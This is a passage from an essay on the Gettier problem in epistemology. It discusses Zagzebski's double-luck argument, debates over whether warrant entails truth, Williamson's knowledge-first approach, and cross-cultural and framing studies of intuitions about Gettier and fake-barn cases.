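Plantinga came to accept the objection. Church's *50 Years of Gettier* (2015) traces the amendments he made in response to it and to a case from Peter Klein. In Klein's case, Ms Jones believes that she owns a working Ford. Another vehicle wrecks it while it is parked outside her office, but she has just won a new Ford in her company's lottery, so her belief is still true. Plantinga added a condition on the person's immediate circumstances. Roughly, her way of forming the belief has to produce a true belief in every sufficiently similar situation. This condition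 is close to safety, and Plantinga intended it to ensure that no false belief has enough warrant for knowledge. He therefore gave up the assumption that X does not guarantee truth. Church thinks that the amended versions fail as well.

The case of Dr Jones concerns the no-defeaters condition. If the condition excludes any belief that some truth would undermine, it excludes every false belief, because the fact that the belief is false would undermine it. Zagzebski therefore considered a weaker condition, under which only evidence accessible to the person counts.

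Dr Jones believes that her patient has a certain virus. His symptoms fit it and no other known virus, and a blood test shows very high levels of antibodies against it. All her evidence is true, and no evidence available to her counts significantly against the diagnosis. But an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies are left over from an old infection, kept high by the patient's unusual biochemistry. So far her belief is false. If he has also just caught the virus she has in mind, too recently for it to affect his symptoms or his blood, her belief is true, but her evidence has nothing to do with the infection that makes it true.

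This case is less conclusive than Mary's. Zagzebski says the doctor has no false belief even closely related to the diagnosis, but a doctor would presumably believe that the virus is causing the symptoms, which is false. Lehrer and Paxson's restricted condition counts a truth as a defeater if the person is justified in believing it false. Dr Jones is justified in rejecting the truth that something else is causing the symptoms, so on their account her justification is defeated and she does not have knowledge. The example refutes weaker conditions about defeaters, but not theirs.

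### The arithmetic of double luck

Some invented figures help to show how often such cases would arise. Take 1,000 beliefs that have X, and suppose that X connects them with the truth in the intended way 95 per cent of the time. In the other 50 cases the connection fails. If each of those beliefs has an independent 10 per cent chance of being true anyway, then on average 5 are true by luck and 45 are false. Write r for the rate at which the connection works and q for the chance that a belief is true when it doesn't:

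share of Gettier cases = (1 − r) × q = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005

So 0.5 per cent of beliefs with X are Gettier cases. If r rises to 99 per cent, the share falls to 0.1 per cent, and at 99.9 per cent to 0.01 per cent. It reaches zero only if the connection never fails (r = 1) or if a belief is never true when it fails (q = 0).

If we judge definitions by how often they go wrong, philosophers could keep reducing the errors as long as they could make X more reliable. But rare counterexamples would still refute each new definition.

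### The ways out

Zagzebski named three ways to avoid the conclusion. One is to define X so that no false belief can have it. The truth requirement then becomes redundant, and knowledge is belief with X. She found few philosophers who supported this openly. Church argues in *The Gettier Problem* that it risks scepticism, because we may never have an X that rules out error.

That risk depends on what X is. If X is evidence, requiring it to guarantee truth would leave people knowing almost nothing, because such evidence is extremely rare. But X can also be a fact about how the belief came about, such as "the barn in front of her caused her to believe that there is a barn in front of her." This condition guarantees that her belief is true, and people who look at barns meet it all the time, whether or not they can prove that they do.

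Another way to avoid the problem is to make X almost independent of truth. Perhaps Plato, Spinoza, Kant and Hegel were all justified in their metaphysical theories, though most of those theories must be false. If one of them turned out to be right, some philosophers might say that its author knew it. This makes cases of double luck more common. If r is only 20 per cent and q is still 10 per cent, then 8 per cent of beliefs with X are true by luck. Out of every 1,000 such beliefs, 280 are true, 80 of them by luck. The approach works only because someone who allows that much luck in knowledge has no reason to deny that Smith knows that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket.

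Hetherington (2012), in *The Gettier-illusion*, also defends JTB against these cases, on different grounds. He argues that epistemologists who deny that Gettier cases involve knowledge are requiring infallibility without noticing. This is hard to accept, because the same epistemologists would say that Mary knows her husband is in his chair on ordinary evenings, when he is there and her evidence is just as fallible.

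Zagzebski's last suggestion is to keep a fallible X and add a clause about luck. The clause has to explain luck in other terms, or it only names the problem. On the usual account, an event is lucky if it happens but would not have happened in many of the most similar situations. Borges discusses a counterexample by Jennifer Lackey. Sophie buries her treasure at the one spot in the northwest of an island where roses will grow. Vincent, who loves that part of the island, later goes there to plant a rose bush and digs up the treasure. He would have found it in almost any similar situation, but he still seems very lucky. Pritchard replies that the find was surprising but not lucky. Borges rejects that reply and argues that the only workable account of luck relies on the notion of knowledge. If so, an analysis of knowledge that used this account would be circular.

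Another way out, which Zagzebski did not list, is to drop the requirement of truth. *Empiricism, Epistemology and the Gettier Problem* (Norton, 2026) proposes this for knowledge of contingent facts, which would then be just well-justified belief. The man who reads noon from a stopped clock would know that it was noon, and would know it equally well if it were really three o'clock. Norton argues that we can never establish such truths beyond the strength of our evidence, so nobody can confirm that a requirement of truth has been met. But a definition of knowledge need not give us a way to check whether someone has it. Norton's proposal also implies, implausibly, that Smith knew Jones was going to get the job, even though Smith got it himself.

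### Can luck make a belief true without changing X?

The argument depends on premise 5, that the lucky change does not affect X. This is plainly true for Plantinga's original theory, since seating Mary's husband in a corner does not affect her eyes, the light or her habits. It is less obvious when X includes facts about the person's surroundings.

In *Warrant Entails Truth* (1995), Merricks tried to establish the premise in general. He used "warrant" to mean whatever turns true belief into knowledge, without assuming any theory of what that is.

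1. Suppose that you falsely believe that Jones owns a Ford Escort, and that your belief has warrant.
2. Imagine a situation that differs only in one respect. Seconds before you formed the belief, Jones's aunt died thousands of miles away and left him an Escort. Neither you nor Jones has heard.
3. A death so remote could not take away your belief's warrant, so the belief still has it, and it is now true.
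4. By definition, a true belief with warrant is knowledge.
5. But your belief is true by accident, and no accidentally true belief is knowledge.
6. This is a contradiction, so a false belief cannot have warrant.

Merricks's claim is about warrant, meaning everything that knowledge requires besides true belief. He accepts that a person can be justified in believing something false, so his claim is compatible with fallibilism in Gettier's sense. His argument doesn't apply to beliefs that could not have been true, such as a mistaken sum, because no accident could make them true and q is therefore zero. But Merricks thought a theory would be strange if it allowed a mistaken sum to have warrant while ruling out warrant for a mistaken belief that there is a dog nearby.

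Ryan (1996) argued in *Does Warrant Entail Truth?* that Merricks had not proved his conclusion. Merricks (1997) says in *More On Warrant's Entailing Truth* that Ryan's proposal amounts to saying that a belief has warrant if it is justified and either false or non-accidentally true. On this definition, every justified false belief has warrant, and loses it as soon as luck makes the belief true. The definition is contrived, but it shows that premise 5 does not follow from premise 1.

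Merricks replied that a belief cannot gain warrant unless something about the person's situation improves, and becoming false is not an improvement. Suppose someone sees a hologram of a pear and believes there is a pear on the table. Adding a real pear to the table changes her situation but does not make it worse. So if her belief had warrant before the pear was added, it still has warrant afterwards, when it is true by accident.

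*Infallibilism and Gettier's Legacy* (Howard-Snyder, Howard-Snyder and Feit 2003) proposes a less contrived condition that also blocks the step. A belief has warrant only if, were it true, it would not be accidentally true. A belief is accidentally true, in the paper's sense, when what makes it true is not properly related to the person's reasons for it or to the processes that produced it. A false belief can meet this condition. In the paper's example, a zookeeper has accidentally poisoned the zoo's only zebra and painted a mule to replace it, and a visitor falsely believes that there is a zebra in the pen. If there had been a zebra there, that would most likely have been because the keeper had not poisoned the first one or had found another, and the visitor would have been looking at a zebra. An accidentally true belief can never meet the condition, so no belief in a Gettier case does.

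In Mary's case, her belief is false when her husband is out and his brother is in the chair. The belief still meets the condition if her husband would have been in that chair had he been in the room. Once he is sitting out of sight in the corner, everything looks the same to her, but the belief no longer meets the condition. Here the change that makes her belief true also removes something that knowledge requires.

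Howard-Snyder and colleagues answered the story of the aunt in a similar way. If the original situation already included an aunt who was about to die and leave Jones an Escort, then your belief would have been true only by accident if it had been true, so it never had warrant. If there was no such aunt, adding her and her will makes a relevant difference, however far away she lives. To reach his general conclusion, Merricks has to assume that every false belief with a claim to warrant would likewise have been true only by accident if it had been true. Howard-Snyder and colleagues saw no reason to believe that, and Merricks himself had granted that the premise in question was not self-evident and rested on examples.

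They seem right that the aunt's distance is irrelevant, because what matters is whether the thing that makes the belief true is connected with the reasons for it, however far away that thing is. But their condition leaves "properly related" undefined, and philosophers had spent forty years trying to define that relation. Zagzebski conceded that the condition excludes Gettier cases, but called it vague and ad hoc. They replied that they were stating a constraint that any definition of knowledge has to meet, not defining knowledge. They also did not claim that false beliefs can in fact have warrant.

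Moon (2012), in *Warrant Does Entail Truth*, wrote that their objections had gone unanswered, and gave a new argument for Merricks's conclusion. Moon argued that being non-accidentally true is part of what it is for a belief to be knowledge, and that this property cannot be split into truth and a separate ingredient because it is a relation between the fact and the person's reasons. If warrant were a separate ingredient that false beliefs could also have, adding truth to it would not produce that relation. Moon also doubted that the zebra example supports the possibility of a warranted false belief. If there had been a zebra in the pen, the belief would have been true, but a zebra would also have caused it, so the visitor's belief may have lacked more than truth.

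### Which definitions the argument covers

Zagzebski's procedure works against JTB, simple reliabilism and Plantinga's original theory. A false belief can meet the condition that each adds to true belief, and luck can then make the belief true without affecting whether it meets that condition. The procedure also works against Clark's requirement of true grounds if unstated assumptions don't count as grounds, because all of Dr Jones's evidence is true. Requiring more reliable processes or stronger evidence would not have saved any of these definitions unless they guaranteed truth.

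Most of the other repairs already guaranteed that a belief meeting their conditions is true. Goldman's causal test excludes false beliefs because a fact that does not exist cannot cause a belief. If S believes P and P is false, the nearest world where P is false is our own, and she believes P there, so her belief is not sensitive. It is not safe either, because a safe belief has to be true in nearby worlds, including our own. Lehrer and Paxson's condition excludes false beliefs because someone who is justified in believing P is justified in rejecting its denial, so the denial counts as a defeater if it is true. Sosa's later requirement that a belief be true because of the person's ability also guarantees truth. Merricks lists Lehrer, Pollock, Nozick, Dretske and Goldman among those whose theories guarantee truth, and adds that some of them may not have noticed.

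Philosophers found counterexamples to these definitions too, so Zagzebski's argument cannot explain the whole history. Some of these counterexamples involve a different kind of luck. Zagzebski describes the fake barns as a case of double luck, because Henry is unlucky that eyesight is unreliable in that district and lucky to be looking at a real barn. But Church, following Pritchard, distinguishes Henry from Smith, because Smith's reasons have nothing to do with what makes him right, whereas Henry sees the barn his belief is about. To turn a false belief about a facade into Henry's true one, we would have to replace the facade with a barn, which changes what causes the belief. So the procedure does not produce a counterexample to the causal theory, even though Henry's case is a problem for it.

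Church tries to extend the argument to causal theories with another case. Someone seems to see a spring in a box and believes that there is one in it. She is seeing a hologram that mirrors have produced from a real spring hidden elsewhere in the box. The fact that there is a spring in the box causes her belief, but she does not seem to know it. Church says that the theory only appeared to guarantee truth, because the mirrors could have reflected a spring under the floorboards in the same way, making her belief false. But in that version there is no spring in the box, so no such fact could have caused her belief, and the theory does not count her belief as having X. The example is still a good objection to a simple causal theory, and it shows that a definition can guarantee truth and still be wrong.

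An X that guarantees truth is easy to find. If X is "justified and true", no false belief has X, but the definition still covers the same beliefs as JTB, so Smith's case is still a counterexample. To avoid such counterexamples, a definition needs an X that a belief lacks whenever it is true only by accident.

Zagzebski's argument can only show that a condition is too weak, so it also does not predict counterexamples in which a definition excludes knowledge, such as the cases of Tom Grabit's mother, the rubbish chute and the guest who nearly came dressed as Michael. It may still help explain why such cases became common. Howard-Snyder and colleagues document that Nozick, Dretske and the defeasibility theorists adopted conditions strong enough to guarantee truth because they wanted to exclude Gettier cases. A stronger condition is also more likely to exclude ordinary knowledge.

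## Do the failures show that knowledge cannot be analyzed?

Zagzebski's argument leaves open whether a definition of some other kind could succeed. Timothy Williamson argued in *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) that philosophers have no good reason to expect that one will. He proposed treating knowledge as basic and using it to explain belief, justification and evidence, an approach now called knowledge-first epistemology.

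Part of the idea is much older than Gettier. Longworth and Wimmer (2022) quote John Cook Wilson, who died in 1915, as writing that we "cannot construct knowing" out of any elements. Hardly anyone had proposed a definition of knowledge by then, so he was not drawing a lesson from failed ones. Williamson could cite decades of failed definitions, but he also had arguments that do not depend on them.

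### Red and coloured

Knowledge requires true belief, and true belief is not enough for knowledge. Williamson (2000, ch. 1) calls it a fallacy to conclude that something must make up the difference, though people who look for a condition to add to true belief usually reason this way. Being red likewise requires being coloured, and being coloured is not enough for being red. But the only condition that can be added to "coloured" to get "red" is redness itself, or one that mentions it, such as "red if coloured".

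He also uses the example of parents and ancestors. Every parent is an ancestor, but people explain "ancestor" through "parent" (your ancestors are your parents, their parents, and so on) rather than thinking of a parent as an ancestor with some further feature. Defining a parent as an ancestor with no other ancestor in between works for most families, but it fails for Antigone's. Her mother, Jocasta, is also the mother of her father, Oedipus, so Oedipus stands between Jocasta and Antigone. Perhaps knowing entails believing for a similar reason, because we have to explain belief through knowledge.

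Cassam (2009), in *What is Knowledge?*, replied that red is a bad example. Since Locke, philosophers who analyze concepts have said that only complex concepts have analyses, and red is their standard example of a simple one. Its lack of an analysis is therefore no evidence about knowledge unless knowledge is simple too, which Williamson did not show. Cassam is right about this, but Williamson only has to show that finding two necessary conditions is no reason to expect the rest. Red is enough to show that, though it gives no reason to think that knowledge cannot be defined.

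Another of Williamson's arguments, if it worked, would show that knowledge cannot be analyzed as justified true belief. He holds that knowing is purely a state of mind, and that the concept of knowing is therefore purely mental. Truth is not a mental concept, so "justified true belief", which has truth as an ingredient, is not purely mental and cannot be the same concept as knowing. Cassam tries the same reasoning on bachelors. If "bachelor" were purely about marital status, being a bachelor would not be the same as being an unmarried man, because "unmarried man" has "man" as an ingredient. But "bachelor" was never purely about marital status, and a defender of the justified true belief analysis can likewise say that knowledge was never purely mental. Cassam doubts that people have any view on whether knowledge is purely mental before they take up philosophy.

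Even if the argument works, it does not rule out a correct list of conditions. Williamson grants that two different concepts can refer to the same thing, as "gold" and "the element with atomic number 79" do. So a list could be right in every case without being what anyone means by "know".

### The recombination test

Williamson also argues that knowledge does not divide into a part inside the person and a part outside her. A condition is internal if it depends only on what is going on inside the person, and environmental if it depends only on her surroundings. A condition is composite if it combines an internal condition with an environmental one and requires nothing more. Otherwise it is prime. Believing truly that it is raining is composite, at least roughly, because the belief is internal and the rain is environmental. JTB is also composite if justification is internal, as many philosophers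 think.

We can test whether knowledge is composite by combining what is internal to the knower in one case of knowledge with what is external to the knower in another. The following example about testimony is slightly adapted from one of Williamson's, which *Prime Cuts and the Method of Recombination* (Ruben, 2020) sets out.

1. Two informants, Smith and Brown, both tell you that the mayor rigged the election, and he did. Smith is trustworthy and Brown is not. You trust Smith but not Brown, so you know that the mayor rigged the election.
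2. This time Brown is the trustworthy one, and you trust Brown but not Smith. Again you know.
3. Now combine your state of mind from case 1 with the surroundings from case 2. You trust Smith, but only Brown is trustworthy. You do not know.

Suppose knowledge were composite, so that you know something exactly when an internal condition I and an environmental condition E both hold. You know in case 1, so I holds there. It also holds in case 3, where your internal state is the same as in case 1. You know in case 2, so E holds there. It also holds in case 3, where your surroundings are the same as in case 2. Both conditions therefore hold in case 3, so you should know there too, but you don't. The argument works for any I and E.

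Ruben thinks the test fails because, if the two conditions mention Smith and Brown, no epistemologist would put them in a definition of knowledge, and if they don't, there is nothing to recombine. But the conditions can be general as long as the cases are specific. For example, the conditions could be that you trust someone who accuses the mayor and that someone trustworthy accuses him. Both hold in case 3. Ruben rejects a similar pair because it leaves out who it was that you believed. It does, but adding this means adding a link between you and your surroundings, which is neither internal nor environmental. *Is Knowledge Composite or Prime?* (2006), a blog post, objects that case 3 omits something external from case 2, namely that reliable testimony produced your belief. But what produced your belief depends partly on whom you trust, so it is not a fact about your surroundings alone.

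The post does better against another of Williamson's examples. Because of a brain lesion, a person can see only what is on her right. There is water on her right and gin that looks just like it on her left. She could easily have been looking at the gin, so perhaps she no more knows that she sees water than Henry knows that he sees a barn.

Williamson is probably right that knowledge is prime, but a prime condition can still be easy to define. Suppose that a red key opens only a red door and a blue key only a blue door. One person has the red key at the red door, and another has the blue key at the blue door. Someone with the red key at the blue door cannot get in. Having a key that opens the door in front of you is therefore prime by the recombination test, because it does not amount to one condition on the key and another on the door. Yet its definition is simply that the key fits the lock.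 Goldman's causal connection, sensitivity and safety are also relations between a person and her surroundings, so primeness is no objection to them. It does rule out JTB with internal justification, which Gettier had already refuted.

### A theory without a reduction

Williamson offers a positive account of knowledge in place of an analysis. An attitude is factive if a person can have it only towards something true. Seeing that it is raining and remembering that it rained are factive, but hoping and believing are not. Williamson proposes that knowing is the most general factive mental state, meaning that anyone in a factive mental state towards a proposition also knows it. If you see that it is raining, for example, you know that it is. He compares knowing to being coloured, since anything that is red, green or any other colour is also coloured.

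This proposal identifies knowledge uniquely. Its two rules are that "know" stands for a factive mental state and that anyone in a factive mental state towards something knows it. Suppose the same rules held for another word, "schnow". Anyone who knows something is in a factive mental state towards it, and therefore schnows it. By the same reasoning, anyone who schnows something knows it, so the two words apply to the same cases.

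The account still doesn't help anyone decide whether Smith knows. True belief also guarantees truth, so Williamson has to deny that it is a factive mental state, or every true belief would be knowledge. His reason is that a true belief is a mental state plus an outside fact, but a defender of JTB thinks the same about knowledge. Knowing is also one of the factive states, so to find out whether Smith is in any of them, we first have to decide whether he knows. Gettier cases cannot refute the account, but it does not predict the verdicts about them.

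Williamson is more definite about belief and evidence. He suggests that believing something is roughly treating it as if one knew it, for instance by relying on it when deciding what to do. He reached this definition by the usual method of proposing one and testing it on cases. A simpler version defines belief as an attitude that the person cannot tell apart from knowing. It wrongly counts an animal's desire for there to be food as a belief if the animal has no concept of knowledge, and it wrongly excludes the belief of someone who believes in a god by a leap of faith and is aware that she doesn't know. Williamson does not claim that the definition he settled on is exact.

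Williamson (2009), in *Probability and Danger*, holds that a person's evidence is what that person knows. Suppose that Lincoln has just died and a well-informed citizen has not heard. The citizen still reasonably believes that Lincoln is President and thinks he knows it, but he does not, because it is false. On this view, the claim that Lincoln is President was part of his evidence a minute earlier and no longer is, although nothing he could notice has changed. People can therefore be wrong about what their own evidence is. Williamson uses the same idea to answer a sceptic who argues that you know no more than the victim of a deceiving demon, because you would be in the same state of mind if you were the victim. He replies that knowing is itself a state of mind, so your state of mind is different from the victim's, even though the victim could not tell the difference.

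Philosophers who think that people in indistinguishable situations must have the same evidence reject these claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that there is no very straightforward argument for putting knowledge first. The case for it rests largely on how well the resulting theories do. Williamson's account leaves a gap because it does not mention justification, causes or reliability, though all three plainly affect whether people know things. He suggests that a person can be in some states, such as remembering, only if she entered them in the right way, but he only outlines this strategy.

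Aidan McGlynn's *Knowledge First?* (2014) distinguishes several respects in which knowledge might come first. The distinction is useful because a philosopher can agree that knowledge has no analysis and still deny that it explains belief, justification or evidence. According to the review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, McGlynn has the modest aim of tipping the balance back in favour of the traditional view, in which explanations start from belief, justification and evidence.

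Cassam also proposes a non-reductive account of knowledge, based on how people explain that someone knows something. If someone asks how you know there is a bittern, a marsh bird, in the garden, "I can see it" is a good answer and "I guessed" is not. On his account, knowledge is something we can explain a person's having by saying that she saw it, read it, calculated it, or got it in one of an open-ended list of other ways. He compares this with the American Psychiatric Association's criteria for depression, which require at least five of nine symptoms nearly every day for two weeks. One of the main criteria is a persistent depressed mood, which makes them circular as a definition, but clinicians can still use them.

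### How much do the failures prove?

The claim that knowledge is unanalyzable could mean that no set of conditions stated in other terms, however long, fits every case. This is hard to believe. Presumably two people could not differ in what they know if they, their histories and their surroundings were exactly alike in every other respect. If so, an endless list of every possible situation in which someone knows something, described without mentioning knowledge, would fit every case, although nobody could write the list or learn anything from it.

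A more plausible claim is that knowledge has no analysis short enough for a person to state and use. This differs from the claim that knowledge has no non-circular analysis, because conditions can be short, correct and informative and still fail as an analysis if people need the concept of knowledge to apply them. Williamson thinks people often need it to apply safety. Rodrigues (2012) argues that Williamson's case succeeds only on a common but overly rigid understanding of "analysis", and that a looser one allows knowledge to be explained through other concepts.

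Williamson's argument from past failures is that critics kept refuting ever more complex analyses with ever more complex counterexamples, just as one would expect if there were no analysis to find. One would expect the same if the only analysis were too long to find. Some invented figures show the difference this makes. Suppose it is equally likely at the start that knowledge has a short analysis, that it has only a long one, and that it has only circular ones. If there is a short one, let each attempt have a 5 per cent chance of finding it. The chance that a hundred independent attempts would all miss it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. After a hundred failures,

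P(short analysis) = 0.006 / (0.006 + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.003

The probability of a short analysis has fallen from a third to about 0.3 per cent. But the other two possibilities are still equally likely, because every attempt would have failed if either were true.

The actual attempts were not independent, because most of them added something to true belief. If a hundred of them were equivalent to only ten independent ones, the chance that they would all miss a short analysis, if one exists, would be about 60 per cent, and the probability that one exists would fall only to 23 per cent. For conditions that a false belief can also meet, Zagzebski's argument is better evidence than a count of failures. The other attempts are variants of a few ideas, such as causal connection, sensitivity and safety, so they make a small sample.

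Williamson could reply that a short analysis was unlikely to begin with. He thinks "bachelor" is unusual in having one, and that attempts to analyze meaning and causation have gone no better than attempts to analyze knowledge. Some concepts must be basic, because analyzing every concept in terms of more basic ones would never end, but this doesn't show that knowledge is one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Jerry Fodor for the claim that few interesting concepts have analyses, and gives hydrogen as an example of something without one. Hydrogen is an odd example, because chemists can define it exactly as the element whose atoms have one proton. It lacks an analysis only in the sense that people can have the concept without knowing about protons.

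Cassam makes two further objections to the argument from failures, that fifty years is not long in philosophy and that someone has to show that every existing analysis has failed. The first is slightly weaker now that more than sixty years have passed. Williamson's view of evidence makes the second harder for him to answer. If evidence is what people know, a verdict about a case is evidence against a definition only if philosophers know that the verdict is right, and they may not know this in the cases of Henry or the party guest. Daniel Greco raised a related problem in a review of Williamson's latest book, that its treatment of "data" is in tension with Williamson's earlier discussions of evidence. A commenter on *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* (Leiter 2025) agreed.

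The failures are good evidence that no short condition added to true belief will define knowledge, but much weaker evidence against definitions that don't start from true belief. Similarly, people tried for some two thousand years to divide any given angle into three equal parts with a compass and an unmarked ruler, until Pierre Wantzel proved in 1837 that no such method works for every angle. It would have been right to conclude from their failures that those tools were not enough, but wrong to conclude that no method existed, because Archimedes had one that needed only two marks on the ruler.

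## Are the intuitions about cases unreliable or inconsistent?

Philosophers rejected JTB and many later definitions because of their judgements, often called intuitions, about cases such as Smith's and Henry's. If these intuitions are poor evidence, some of the rejected definitions may be right.

Critics of the method of cases have made three complaints. People from different backgrounds may disagree about a case. One person's judgement may shift with something irrelevant, such as which story she read just before. And even shared, stable judgements may contradict each other. Researchers can use surveys to find disagreement and experiments to find the effects of order or wording, but they need an argument to show a contradiction.

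### Do people from different cultures agree?

Weinberg, Nichols and Stich (2001), in *Normativity and Epistemic Intuitions*, gave undergraduates at Rutgers University a Gettier case. Bob's friend Jill has driven a Buick for many years, so Bob thinks she drives an American car. He doesn't know that someone has stolen the Buick and that Jill has replaced it with a Pontiac, which is also American. The students had to choose whether Bob "really knows" or "only believes" that Jill drives an American car.

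| Students' background | Only believes | Really knows | Share denying knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 49 | 17 | 74% |
| East Asian | 10 | 13 | 43% |
| Indian subcontinent | 9 | 14 | 39% |

Weinberg and his co-authors had predicted the East Asian result because psychologists had reported that East Asians rely more on similarity when they classify things, while Westerners rely more on causes. Bob's belief closely resembles ordinary knowledge except in its causes. Weinberg's group had no explanation for the South Asian result. Still, they concluded that the right response to epistemologists who appeal to "our" intuitions is "What do you mean 'we'?", because those epistemologists are describing a local culture.

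If the groups really agreed, differences this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. But the experimenters compared several groups on several stories, which makes it more likely that at least one difference arose by chance. The two smaller groups also had only 23 students each, so the true share of East Asian students who would say that Bob knows could plausibly be anywhere from about 37 to 74 per cent.

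Other researchers could not reproduce the result. *No Cross-Cultural Differences in the Gettier Car Case Intuition* (Kim and Yuan, 2015) repeated the test with the same story and found no difference between cultures. Hamid Seyedsayamdost also failed to find the difference, using two samples recruited online and two in person. Jennifer Nagel and colleagues reported in 2013 that lay people are generally unwilling to credit anyone with knowledge in a Gettier case, and found no difference between ethnic groups. Their sample included only 24 East Asians, so they could easily have missed a difference. In the same year, John Turri showed one of the original stories, in stages, to 27 people in India, and 85 per cent denied that the character had knowledge.

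Machery, Stich (a co-author of the 2001 paper) and colleagues pointed out in *Gettier Across Cultures* (2015) that the earlier studies they reviewed had all used English. They therefore asked people in the United States, Brazil, India and Japan about two stories, in English, Portuguese, Bengali and Japanese. In one story, Paul's wife is late home, and a hospital tells him by phone that it has admitted a Mary Jones after a car crash. The patient is another woman with the same name as his wife, but his wife has had a heart attack and is in a different hospital. In the other, Victor shows Luke faked holiday photographs, so Luke believes that one of his colleagues has been to Las Vegas. Victor stayed at home, but another colleague, Monica, secretly went.

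The main analysis covered 245 of the 521 participants. The researchers left out those who failed basic checks and those who thought that the character's belief was unjustified, since their answers could not test JTB. One question asked whether the character knows, and a second offered a choice between "knows" and "feels like she knows, but doesn't actually know". On the second question, between 65 and 95 per cent said that she doesn't actually know, depending on the country and the story, and the four countries did not differ significantly.

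On the plain question, however, only about a third of the Bengali speakers denied knowledge. Machery and colleagues suspect that the Bengali verb covers some of what English speakers call believing. That is plausible, but the result also shows how much people's answers depend on the wording, because the same people answered both questions about the same story. Hardly anyone denied knowledge in a control story about a man looking at a red table in good light, so the contrastive question did not simply push everyone towards denial.

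A much larger test produced a weaker effect. Hall, Schmidt and colleagues (2024), in *Registered Replication Report*, collected answers from 4,724 people in 19 regions. Everyone judged both Gettier cases and ordinary justified true beliefs, in three stories. People were 1.86 times more likely to credit the ordinary believer with knowledge than the believer in the Gettier case. Suppose 80 per cent credited the ordinary believer. Then about 43 per cent credited the Gettier believer if the figure compares percentages, or about 68 per cent if it compares odds, as such analyses often do. Either way, the general population only tends towards the verdict that philosophers treat as obvious, and in some stories a large minority or even a majority disagrees.

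These studies have undermined most of the evidence that the Gettier judgement is specific to one culture, but they have not shown that the method of cases is reliable in general. Machery and colleagues note that judgements about another famous example, which concerns whom a name refers to, vary robustly between cultures. In Daily Nous' *Philosophical Intuitions and Demographic Differences*, Machery and Stich have since defended the wider claim that philosophical intuitions vary significantly between demographic groups.

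### Which cases divide people?

People's answers depend more on the kind of Gettier case than on where they live. In one case, Katie leaves a blue pen on the table, and while she showers, a thief takes it and leaves an identical one. Katie still believes, truly and with good reason, that there is a blue pen on the table. Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman used stories like this in 2012 and found that lay people often say the person knows.

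A later British study, *Knowledge attribution, socioeconomic status, and education*, repeated one of these stories, about a watch. Of 132 respondents, 72 per cent said that the person knew, compared with 74 per cent in a plain case of knowledge. In another Gettier case, about a car, only 25 per cent said so. The survey also gives reason for caution about all such figures, because 43 per cent credited someone with knowledge of something false. Some of them may have been describing how things seemed to the character, as people do when they say they "just knew" that a losing horse would win.

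A classification by Peter Blouw, Wesley Buckwalter and Turri helps explain the pattern. *Contraexemplos à la Gettier* (Marques Segundo, 2025) describes it as sorting cases by whether the person was ever in touch with the fact that makes her belief true, whether something threatened that fact, and whether another fact took its place. Smith was never in touch with the coins in his pocket. Katie saw her pen, but a very similar fact replaced the one she saw. Henry sees the barn that makes his belief true, and the facades only threaten to mislead him.

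The story about Jill's Buick resembles Katie's, because Bob was right about the Buick before the Pontiac replaced it. The hospital and Las Vegas stories resemble Smith's. So the strongest evidence of agreement across cultures comes from the cases most like Gettier's own, in which the person was never in touch with the relevant fact.

There is much less agreement about fake barns. In a 2014 survey of the public by David Colaço and colleagues, most people said that the person knew, though they were a little less inclined to say so than in a normal case. Adding more fakes made no difference, and older people were less willing than younger ones to say that the person knew. Turri, Buckwalter and Blouw found no sign that people treated a genuine object surrounded by counterfeits differently from an ordinary one. Hall and colleagues used their story as one of the three, and it produced the smallest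 effect.

Philosophers may not be typical judges either. Starmans and Friedman later found that philosophers' judgments differed strikingly from those of academics in other subjects. Philosophers could be noticing something other people miss, or philosophy students could be learning to give the accepted answer, with those who won't give it leaving the subject. Weinberg and colleagues suspected the second explanation. A survey of people's judgments cannot settle this, because it doesn't show whose judgments are right.

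Some of the disagreement may also be only apparent. Ernest Sosa objected to the 2001 study on the grounds that readers always fill in details that a story leaves out. Two people who imagine different things about how Bob keeps up with Jill's life can give different answers without disagreeing about what knowledge is. This is a fair point about very short stories, but it applies equally to agreement, since people who give the same answer may also be judging different situations.

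### Do order and wording change the answers?

The clearest evidence of instability comes from a case that is not a Gettier case. A falling rock rewires Charles's brain so that he is always right about the temperature, though he doesn't realize this. He believes it is 71 degrees in his room, and it is. Whether Charles knows this cannot depend on what someone read before his story, but Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg showed in 2008 that people were more willing to say he knows after reading a clear case of ignorance, and less willing after reading a clear case of knowledge.

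Judgements about Gettier cases seem steadier. Hawke and Schoonen (2020) draw on a review by Edouard Machery in *Are Gettier cases disturbing?* and report that these judgements vary negligibly between demographic groups, and that order and framing have only small to moderate effects. Effects of that size can change the percentages without reversing the majority, and they matter most where opinion is close to evenly divided, as with Charles or Henry.

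The evidence for some supposed framing effects is weaker than it looks. In the 2001 study, 32 per cent of Western students but only 12 per cent of East Asian students said that Charles knows. When scientists sent by the elders of his community did the rewiring, the figures were 35 and 25 per cent, and the difference between the groups was no longer statistically significant. Weinberg and his co-authors took this as a sign that East Asian students care more about community approval, but the East Asian percentages represent only three students out of 25 and five out of 20.

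Another result in the same study's appendix is more troubling. Jim believes, on good evidence, that nicotine without smoking does not cause cancer. The story adds that tobacco companies could have faked the evidence but did not. Jim's belief is not true by luck, yet 59 of 66 Western students (89 per cent) said that he only believes it. A smaller share denied knowledge to Bob, whose belief was true by luck.

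Merely mentioning a possible error therefore seems to make people deny knowledge, much as Goldman suspected when he discussed Henry. Every Gettier story mentions an error, so some of the people who deny that Bob or Paul knows may be reacting to the mention of error rather than to luck. The red table story can't test for this, because nothing in it suggests that anyone could be wrong. A better control would be a story that raises the same possibility of error and then rules it out.

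### Moving the fake barns

Even steady judgements about cases can be inconsistent with one another. Tamar Gendler and John Hawthorne explored this in *The Real Guide to Fake Barns* (2005) by varying the details of the barn story to see whether the verdict about Henry changed. Here are some variations of that kind.

1. Facades surround the real barn that Henry is looking at. Many philosophers judge that he does not know it is a barn.
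2. The facades are all in the next county, and Henry has no plans to go there. He seems to know.
3. The facades are in the next county, and Henry tossed a coin at the last crossroads to decide which county to visit. The verdict is less clear, though his surroundings are the same as before.
4. Henry has looked at his neighbour's barn every day for years. Overnight, an enemy puts up facades on all the neighbouring farms. In the morning Henry looks at the same barn from the same window. It is hard to believe that he no longer knows it is a barn.

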